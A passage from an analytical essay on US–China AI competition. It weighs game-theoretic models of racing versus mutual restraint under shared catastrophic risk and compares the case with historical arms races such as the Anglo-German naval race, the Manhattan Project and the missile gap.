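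Spending money upfront to prove good intentions works even less well. Once the United States has paid *m*, it gets *V* − *m* from domination and −*m* from restraint, so domination is still better by *V*. An aggressive government would pay, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack.

The United States would have more reason to keep a promise not to attack a rival if it put up a deposit that it would lose only by breaking that promise. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. But a deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and a superpower with advanced AI might be able to take it back by force.

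Patell and Guest also suggest measures that need no new technology:

- write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave;
- appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint;
- require the president to consult Congress before using force, and narrow the exceptions that let a president hide covert action from most of its members;
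- keep talking to rivals, so that they can see whether American intentions are changing.

None of these measures would be enough alone, and some could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might suggest that the United States was about to have such weapons.

Partial reassurance could prevent an attack, because a rival expects domination only if it believes three things: that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, and that Washington will use it. Suppose a rival puts the first two chances at 50 per cent each and the third at 90 per cent. Their product, *p*, is 22.5 per cent, just above the 20 per cent threshold at which an attack certain to work became worthwhile. If reassurance cuts the third chance to 70 per cent, *p* falls to 17.5 per cent and the rival holds back. But if the rival is already sure of the first two, the United States would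 have to bring the third below 20 per cent, which would be far harder.

Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments trust actions more than words. Beijing would weigh any American promise of restraint against U.S. export controls and the stated U.S. aim of dominance.

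## When a shared loss makes restraint rational

A promise of restraint is easier to believe when keeping it serves the country that made it. According to the mutual-loss argument, keeping it does, because the winner of an unsafe race suffers the same ruin as the loser if it loses control of its own system. Even a government that cares only about its own people therefore has a reason to hold back, provided its rival does too.

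### What the case for racing already assumes

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, borrow their premises from people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption. They ask what else would be true if both held, and find three dangers that a country would have to survive in turn:

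1. A rival might attack. A rival that did not grasp the stakes would have no reason to, but then it would not be racing either. A project this large would be hard to hide. A rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then it would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time to spare for safety.
2. The winner might lose control. A system able to overwhelm any army would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.
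3. The winner might lose its form of government. The people in charge of the system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. The United States could beat China and still lose its democracy.

One argument for restraint is that the very rapid jump in ability needed for a decisive advantage is also when AI is hardest to control. If AI improved gradually, other countries would have time to copy it or sabotage it, and nobody would gain such an advantage. But after a rapid jump, methods that worked on one system may fail on a far stronger one, and there is little time to invent others. A country that expects more from winning because it expects a rapid jump should therefore expect more danger too.

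This argument works best against people who expect a sudden jump in AI capability. Someone who wants an AI lead for ordinary economic and military reasons can accept the whole argument and keep competing. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that keeping a general technological advantage over China need not involve a race to superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust game. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for the country that races and 0 for the one that holds back. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which does not fit the game they describe.) With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They infer that even very imperfect inspection could make cooperation possible. That inference depends on the 10, which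 they chose to express how much better off both countries would be without a race.

### Changing the payoffs one at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise it in stages. They warn that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
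|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They also count dangers that don't involve an AI system rebelling. Someone could misuse an obedient system, or a rival could start a preventive war. Many smaller disruptions could wear a society down until it collapsed, or people could gradually hand so much over to obedient systems that nobody was in charge any more. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the danger of rebellion. Five independent dangers with a 5 per cent chance each would give about a 23 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

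They also argue that racing undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. A test that reveals a dangerous model is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. And if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it.

These dangers make a race look terrible, but the two countries are still in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. That changes only if racing alone becomes less attractive than mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case that it does depends on their doubts about domination and their hopes for cooperation.

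The doubts are reasonable. A country might need to be fifteen generations of AI ahead, rather than one, to dominate its rival, and the rival could steal models or sabotage data centres long before the gap grew that wide. An intelligence explosion could widen the gap faster, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and no country would dominate if that happened. The benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety techniques, are harder to judge because they depend on an agreement that nobody has made. Oddly, the two philosophers keep the payoff for racing alone at 4 when they count the dangers, although a country that races alone can also lose control. Including that risk would have strengthened their case.

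They argue that no rival is certain to race no matter what, and that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. This is a fair answer, but they take no position on whether a country should race if its rival were certain to, which is the situation that worries supporters of racing most.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers can show how much the size of the shared loss matters. Two equally matched countries each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each country, so if *C* is 5, it is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

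A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and the risk of one is 15 per cent. If both race, the risk rises to 20 per cent, and each wins half the time when there is no catastrophe. The average payoffs are then:

- 0.85 − 0.15*C* for racing alone;
- −0.15*C* for pausing alone;
- 0.4 − 0.2*C* each if both race;
- 0.5 each if both pause.

If the other country pauses, racing is better when 0.85 − 0.15*C* is more than 0.5, so *C* must be below about 2.3. If the other country races, racing is better when 0.4 − 0.2*C* is more than −0.15*C*, so *C* must be below 8.

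| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Racing alone | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.65 |
| Pausing alone | −0.15 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| Both race | 0.2 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Pausing is always better |

If *C* is below 2.3, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is between 2.3 and 8, they face a trust game. If it is above 8, each should pause even if the other is racing. People who call AI a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a trust game could therefore disagree only about the value of *C*.

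In the trust game, a higher *C* also lowers the trust a country needs in order to pause. At *C* = 3, it should pause only if it is more than 71 per cent sure that its rival will too. At *C* = 5 the threshold falls to 27 per cent, and at *C* = 7 to 7 per cent. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that imperfect inspection might be enough, but only for governments that already regard loss of control as several times worse than winning is good.

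### A catastrophe that comes whoever races

A country that breaks a mutual pause creates the entire 15 per cent risk, while one that joins a race already under way adds five percentage points to a risk it faces anyway. Only those five points can deter it from racing, so *C* has to reach 8 before a country would pause while its rival races. This threshold is sensitive to the size of the added risk.

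| Risk that the second racer adds | Pausing against a racing rival is better if *C* is above |
|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 2.3 |
| 5 percentage points | 8 |
| 1 percentage point | 42 |
| None | No value is high enough |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance scholar David Tan first released in December 2025, centers on the case where leading adds no risk of catastrophe. One player deploys powerful AI first, at a cost of *I*, and the other follows. With probability π the system is safe and the leader collects a prize *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. If the follower gets none of the prize, leading is worth π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and following is worth −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, so each player prefers to lead whenever π*V* is more than *I*.

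Suppose the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the prize is 5, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe means a loss of 20. Leading is then worth −1 and following −4, so both players rush to deploy even though each expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 1.25 to 6.25. A worse catastrophe enlarges the region without making either player more careful. If the loss were 100 instead of 20, the upper end would rise to 26.25.

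Under nuclear deterrence, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, but in the AI race as Tan models it, waiting gives no protection. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects this fatalism and quotes a blunt version of it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button."

The leader has even more reason to race if it thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it gives the rival's system only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, its payoff from following falls from −4 to −6, while its payoff from leading stays at −1. The more it fears a catastrophe, the more reason it has to build the system first. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and an American government that considered Chinese laboratories careless could easily adopt it.

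The model's weakness is that it compares leading only with following, which leaves out the case where nobody deploys. In the example above, both players would then get 0, which is better than −1, so a player who could count on its rival to wait would wait too. In the suicide region, a player does better by deploying than by following, but best if nobody deploys, which makes it a trust game. Tan's result is a strong argument against pausing unilaterally, but it defeats the case for mutual restraint only if somebody is sure to deploy.

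Tan responds to a similar argument in Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. By his account, the paper finds that cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also reports that adding cumulative dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he assumes that it has begun and that the rival will keep accelerating. So their disagreement is more about facts than theory. China's published plans and spending give little sign that its government is committed to building superintelligence whatever the United States does, though several companies in both countries want to build it.

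The same distinction affects Tan's prediction about "warning shots", disasters serious enough to frighten people but not to end everything. He expects them to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, for example by making reckless developers liable or sharing the prize. (In his example with a loss of 20, the follower would have to receive about 44 per cent of the prize for the leader to wait as long as is best for the two players jointly.) He is right if the rival is certain to race, but if it might pause, a warning shot could help even when a second racer adds no risk. In the worked example, raising *C* from 5 to 10 would reduce the confidence a country needs from 52 to 27 per cent.

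### Four strategic worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Edward Roussel and six co-authors ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would suit both countries. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where a safe loss is as good as a safe win, to 1, where the loser gets nothing;
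- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, again measured against a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on who is more capable.

In this model, if a country races and wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is about 5 per cent but who give higher odds for catastrophes in general. A country that pauses removes the danger from its own system but moves more slowly. Somebody still builds superintelligence in the end, so pausing does not mean giving up.

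Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds":

- In Preemption, both countries race, and no other outcome is stable. It is most common when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable.
- In Safe Harmony, both pause.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its chance to overtake.

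For two equally capable countries, their formulas give these boundaries:

| Assumptions | Preemption if *C* is below | Safe Harmony if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1), σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps something (*W* = 0.7), σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The Trust world lies between the two boundaries. The first row is close to the worked example, but the risks are lower, at 15 per cent if both countries race and about 12 per cent if only one does. A lone racer brings less risk because the country that pauses might still win, and its system would be safe. The pausing country wins 18 per cent of the time when capabilities are equal and σ is 0.1, whereas Tan's follower has no such chance.

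Suppose the frontrunner has a large lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a country gains in speed by racing instead of pausing, and the winner takes all with σ at 0.1. Trust then disappears. Both countries race if *C* is below about 1.4, and both pause if it is above 3.6. In between is subversion, where the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. This is unfair to the frontrunner but much safer than a mutual race. The laggard would win only 38 per cent of the time, which puts the total risk at less than 6 per cent. A government that wanted the United States to stay ahead could take some comfort from this, if it were willing to use the lead to pause while China raced.

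In Roussel and colleagues' formula, a higher σ makes cutting corners less likely to change which country wins. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and say that more of it favours a pause. The formula does not quite fit that description, because one country always wins. The model also assumes that each country chooses only once, so neither can watch the other and respond.

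### Restraint that rivals can watch

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time. Safety work advances steadily, but more slowly than AI could at full speed. Once the better of the firms' AI systems gets ahead of what safety work can handle, there is a risk of disaster, which stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by moving no faster than safety work does.

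Let *g* be the speed of safety work as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress increases its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress reduces them. Fudenberg and Koh convert the rising danger of a race into a single "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same. There are three regions:

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
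|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

A firm that paces itself gives up the share 1 − *g* of its possible progress. If both firms slow down, each loses growth of its own but also suffers less from its rival's, so each gives up a net (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up the full (1 − *g*)α. When the benefit of avoiding the shared loss falls between these two amounts, restraint is worthwhile if both firms slow down but not if only one does, and the firms are in something like a trust game.

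With α at 2, β at 1 and safety work moving at half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety work speeds up to nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard can make restraint stable. Faster safety research gives firms less to gain by racing ahead of it. Patience also favors restraint, because the worst hazards of a race come later.

These results depend on where the firms start. If their models are already far beyond what safety work can handle, the leader may keep racing even when the hazard is high, because a pause would mean a long wait without growth while the dangerous model stayed in use. An agreement that would have held early might therefore fail if the parties delay it.

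Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm can hide a new model for a fixed period before deploying it. Both firms pace until one sees that the other has sped up, and then they race. If pacing halves a firm's speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead.

The effect of a lag in seeing a rival's work depends on the hazard. Below the lower cutoff, restraint fails however short the lag is, and above the upper one it can hold however long the lag is. Between the cutoffs, it can hold only if the lag is short. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that stays constant once it begins, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and 0.61 when it is 0.9. Secrecy therefore undermines restraint most when the hazard is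 moderate. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the lag.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The comparison is loose because the firms in their model care only about profit. A government that also valued its citizens' lives would have more reason to hold back, but one that feared conquest would lose more by falling behind.

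### What leaders would have to believe

In most of the models, a large enough shared loss can make restraint rational, at least when a rival might hold back. These models can't show how large a loss leaders have in mind or whether they think it could happen.

Doubting that a catastrophe will happen undermines the case for restraint as much as not caring about one. If one side racing alone creates a risk *p* of catastrophe, the worked example becomes a trust game only when *C* is above (0.5 − *p*)/*p*. To meet that condition, leaders who put the risk at 5 per cent instead of 15 would have to consider a catastrophe more than nine times as bad as a safe win is good, and at 1 per cent, more than 49 times. An official who thinks engineers will switch a dangerous system off will not be persuaded by the mutual-loss argument, however much he values human life.

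The two governments may also disagree about *C*, and a shared loss produces mutual restraint only if both recognise it. If one government puts *C* at 1 and the other at 5, the less worried one will race whatever the other does. The more worried one would prefer a mutual pause, but since it cannot get one, it does better by racing too.

One way to estimate *C* is to ask what people would pay to avoid dying. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses a standard value of life of $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, *C* is above 2.3 unless a safe win is worth more than about $4.3 million to each citizen, which is over 40 years of economic output per person. By this estimate, racing is a bad choice even for a selfish country. But such values come from people's choices about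 small risks, and someone who believes in superintelligence might expect a prize that large. Loss of control might also fall well short of killing everyone.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls showing public fear of AI, Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this shows concern about AI in general, and it does not separate how bad people think a catastrophe would be from how likely they think it is. It is also dated, since Trump has revoked the order and his defence secretary has said that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment.

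Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support after Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development. They also cite a statement on pacing the frontier from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. These people know the technology well, but they do not set government policy, and their companies have kept competing.

Leaders also have to believe that the other side is capable of stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival might never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms might stop at once or race until disaster strikes. Only high trust makes an endless race between two sensible firms unlikely. A government could therefore accept that both sides would lose from a disaster and still race because it believed its rival would never stop.

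The hardest disagreement is over what a rival's victory would mean. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control, they will build it, because that carries the lower risk. They would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too. Katzke and Futerman's payoff table implies a far lower threshold of one in nine.

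When people feared that the first atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean the same way on AI, noting that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. But they also quote an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance in AI "the single greatest risk".

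In the worked example, a safe loss was worth 0. If a government considers it no better than a catastrophe, pausing while its rival races is never worthwhile. A mutual pause is still the best outcome once *C* is above 2.3, but at *C* = 5 the government would have to be 86 per cent sure that its rival would pause before pausing itself, instead of 27 per cent. The required confidence would never fall below about 73 per cent, however terrible the government thought the catastrophe would be.

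## What earlier arms races show

Governments have overestimated a rival's progress before. Britain in 1909 and the United States in the 1940s and again around 1960 feared that a rival was close to a decisive weapon. Each time, the rival had much less than feared, though some of these fears were more reasonable than others.

### Battleships, 1898–1914

Germany started the naval race. Under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900, it set out to build a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the policy, thought such a fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal empire, as 1914-1918-Online's *The Making of a Naval Race* explains. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship powerful enough to make older ones obsolete, and Germany began building the new type too. Germany first planned three large ships a year, then in 1908 raised this to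 four a year for the next four years.

Tirpitz (1920), in *England and the German Fleet*, recalled that Britain did not take his programme seriously at first because it thought Germany lacked the money and technology. He was defending his own record, and a more mundane explanation is that British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906, and then overcorrected.

In late 1908 the British navy learned that Germany had promised contracts for two dreadnoughts months ahead of schedule. According to Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, officials wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. They expected Germany to have 17 dreadnoughts, and possibly 21, by the spring of 1912, against 18 for Britain, but Germany had only ten by then.

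Tirpitz said he had placed the orders early to get a better price, and that one shipyard had started work to avoid laying men off. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because the armour plate usually arrived late. British visitors had reported accurately on the excellent factories, but the surviving intelligence papers contain little about these delays. A Foreign Office official explained that the Germans' stated intentions did not matter, only "what they can do when the need arises".

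Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, publicly corrected his forecast thirteen days after making it, as he later reminded Parliament (Hansard, 1911). Britain still ordered eight dreadnoughts under its 1909 programme, up from two the year before. By then it had another reason to build them, because Austria-Hungary and Italy were starting dreadnoughts of their own.

Both governments tried to negotiate. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Britain wanted Germany to build fewer ships, and German leaders asked for a promise of British neutrality in a European war. 1914-1918-Online describes the talks as hopeless from the start, because neither side would accept an agreement that left it worse off and Tirpitz could block any deal he disliked.

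A month later Winston Churchill, who had taken over the navy, publicly proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would skip five large ships if Germany skipped the three it planned for 1913. That was close to the existing ratio between the fleets, so both countries could have saved a great deal of money without much change in their relative strength. Churchill repeated the offer twice in 1913 without success (Maurer, 2014). The Kaiser replied that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. Tirpitz feared that it would encourage his opponents in parliament, and a halt might also have put shipyard workers out of work. Many British diplomats and opposition politicians also disliked the idea.

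Germany slowed its naval buildup anyway in the winter of 1911–12, when its leaders shifted their spending priority from battleships to the army, according to *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016). The navy had been little use to them in a crisis over Morocco, and Russia's army was recovering from its defeat by Japan. Britain had also made it clear that it would outbuild Germany whatever the cost. By 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction, and Germany had 26.

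The Anglo-German naval race offers some encouragement to people who want the United States to stay far ahead in AI, since Britain's determination to keep its lead persuaded Germany to scale back its efforts. But losing the race also added to a panic among German leaders that their country was losing its place as a world power. 1914-1918-Online describes that panic as a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914.

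Historians disagree about how directly the naval race led to war. Brose (2014), in *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy*, argues that it played a direct part in bringing Britain into the fighting. Stevenson gives more weight to the race between armies. Russia was building railways that by 1917–18 would carry its mobilised troops to the front up to 30 per cent faster, and the German General Staff feared that its own war plan would then stop working. Such a fear makes a preventive attack tempting, because a state expects its chances to be worse if it waits. Yet a similar race between armies in the late 1880s ended in a fairly stable balance.

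The race may also have led to deaths at sea. Some British crews left the doors to their ammunition stores open so they could fire faster. Three British battlecruisers blew up at the Battle of Jutland in 1916, and more than 3,000 men died. Historians still disagree about how much this practice was to blame.

### The atomic bomb

The fear of a German bomb, which led the United States to build its own, was well founded at first. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with the refugee physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

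The two programmes soon diverged. The American one, the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. In 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and they kept the work at the research stage. Estimates put the German programme's cost at about a thousandth of the American figure. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which the Germans never managed. Historians still dispute how far this failure was due to scientific errors, a shortage of resources or reluctance among the scientists.

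American officials did not know how far behind Germany was in building an atomic bomb. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, and they showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted further confirmation, which came the following spring.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but almost nobody followed him and the work continued. He later wrote that some colleagues were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Officials had been discussing Japanese targets since May 1943. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested a bomb in July and dropped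 two on Japan in August.

A programme that starts as a race can therefore outlast the rival that justified it. This case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States was still at war with Japan. But an American AI programme would have its own customers, staff and political supporters, and it might continue even with proof that China was not racing.

The Manhattan Project also offers the closest historical parallel to mutual loss. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen that could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the discussions, was worried enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, the physicist who said he would rather accept Nazi rule than run such a risk. Hans Bethe calculated that the burning gas would lose heat faster than it produced it, so the reaction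 would die out. Later checks confirmed his result.

The scientists took the danger seriously and went ahead only after they had an answer. But a small group settled the question in secret, so no outsider could review the reasoning. In August 1946, after the United States had already exploded several bombs, a report by Teller and two colleagues was reassuring but still called for further work.

Another calculation was badly wrong, even though competent people had checked it carefully, as they had the earlier, correct one. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT, because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The test released the energy of fifteen million tons. Fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom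 died.

Winning the race to the atomic bomb did not give the United States lasting control. It had the only atomic bombs for four years and could not use them to push the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. In August 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb copied largely from an American design that spies had given them. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test.

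### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign.

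President Dwight Eisenhower doubted the missile gap existed. American spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union without finding the expected missile bases, but they had missed large areas, and he did not want to reveal what they had seen. From August 1960, satellites photographed much of the rest. In September 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now usually say about four missiles were ready for use. The first Soviet missile was huge and slow to fuel, so Khrushchev had built only a few while he waited for a better one.

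The mistake resembled Britain's in 1909. Analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could produce, and politicians mistook these estimates for what the Soviet government was doing. Khrushchev encouraged the error because looking stronger than he was helped him, at least until the Americans responded.

Kennedy sped up the American missile programmes early in 1961, months before the estimate fell sharply. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 missiles on submarines. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that year that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The false alarm was only part of the cause, since the Air Force and many in Congress wanted more missiles anyway. But the build-up left the Soviets far behind, which was one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles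 in Cuba in 1962. By about 1970 the Soviets had more intercontinental missiles than the Americans.

Safety suffered on both sides of the nuclear arms race. In October 1960, Soviet engineers under pressure to launch a new missile before a national holiday began repairing it on the launch pad without draining its fuel. The missile exploded and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the Soviet missile forces. The United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise missile attack could not destroy its whole bomber force on the ground. One of these bombers broke up over North Carolina in January 1961 and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

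These cases are better evidence that fear of a rival can make people accept serious dangers than any experiment with a two-pound prize is. They also involve both the country that was ahead and the one that was behind.

These three cases do not show that threats are usually exaggerated, since writers remember them partly because the fears turned out to be wrong. Washington expected the first Soviet atomic bomb several years later than it came, and in the 1960s it repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would build. A government that assumed every alarm was false would also have made serious mistakes.

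### Do arms races lead to war?

Political scientists have tried to find out whether arms races lead to war by studying disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another. They note whether both states had been building up their armed forces quickly beforehand, then compare how often disputes with and without such a buildup became wars.

In 1979, Michael Wallace found an extremely strong link between arms races and the escalation of disputes to war. Critics objected to how he measured arms races and to his choice of disputes, which counted the many pairs of enemies in each world war as separate cases. Paul Diehl changed both in 1983, and most of the link disappeared. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tested the competing measures against different sets of disputes and found a significant link in every combination. Removing the contested world war cases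 made no substantial difference.

| Study | Disputes with an arms race that became wars | Disputes without one that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's percentages show the same pattern as the others, but they rest on very few cases. If arms races made no difference, about two of his 13 arms-race disputes should have become wars, and three did. In the last row, about six of the 53 arms-race disputes should have become wars, and 14 did. That difference is much harder to attribute to chance, though the other 39 disputes ended without war, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them.

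A correlation between arms races and war does not show whether one causes the other. States that expect a war have good reason to arm, so the expectation could explain both the weapons and the fighting. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests of whether the relationship is direct, indirect or spurious.

Studies that start from disputes also have a selection problem. If a build-up frightens a rival so much that no dispute occurs, the case never enters the data, and arms races look more dangerous than they are. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison tried to avoid this in a 2005 study by starting with pairs of states that were already rivals and identifying arms races without first looking for disputes. They found that rivals in an arms race were more likely both to get into disputes and to go to war. Their approach handles the missing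 cases better than it handles causation, because a worsening rivalry could still produce both the arms race and the conflict.

Some evidence also supports deterrence. Data from 161 countries over 75 years support the view that military spending can raise tension at first but prevent conflict in the long run. Sample's later work also found a weaker link between arms races and war when nuclear weapons were involved, which matters here because China and the United States both have them.

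An arms race between rivals seems best read as a warning sign of war, and possibly a cause. It is unclear how far this applies to AI, because these studies measure growth in military budgets or forces. Most AI spending is private and would not appear in them.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Some scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI competition. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military technology, argued in 2021 that it did not meet the usual definition because armed forces were not spending on AI at an abnormal rate. He still thought competition could lead them to field unsafe systems. Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of military technology, has objected that AI is not a weapon and that talk of an arms race makes conflict more likely. By contrast, Rendall and colleagues compare AI with past arms races throughout their article, and Hendrycks and colleagues modelled their deterrence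 plan on nuclear strategy.

Governments were the only buyers of battleships and missiles, so either Britain or Germany could have ended the naval race by cancelling its orders. AI companies have private investors and millions of users, so a government that wants them to slow down has to force them to. Arms makers did lobby, however. In 1906 H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory, warned officials that the German firm Krupp was expanding fast. He was right, but he stood to profit from the response, and Seligmann recounts that a senior naval officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in American technology companies' warnings about China. It would be sensible to seek independent confirmation of those warnings too.

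Commercial use also weakens a financial limit on the race. Battleships earned no revenue, and the cost of maintaining both a navy and an army helped push Germany out of the naval race. Revenue from AI can fund part of its development. AI can also cure diseases or raise living standards, so a country loses more by giving up some AI progress than by building fewer battleships. This makes restraint harder to justify, but it also means that a Chinese advance is not automatically an American loss.

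Copying shortens leads in AI more than it did in nuclear weapons. Soviet spies could steal the design of a bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to spend years producing plutonium, while a stolen AI model needs only suitable chips to run. The United States' four-year monopoly on the atomic bomb did not bring lasting dominance, and a lead of a few months in AI looks even less likely to do so, unless AI improves itself very quickly.

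Satellites settled the missile gap because launch sites are large and hard to mistake for anything else. A photograph of a data centre cannot show what the chips inside are doing. False alarms might therefore last longer than they did in 1909 or 1961, and so might false reassurance. (Whether inspectors could do better than satellites is a separate question.)

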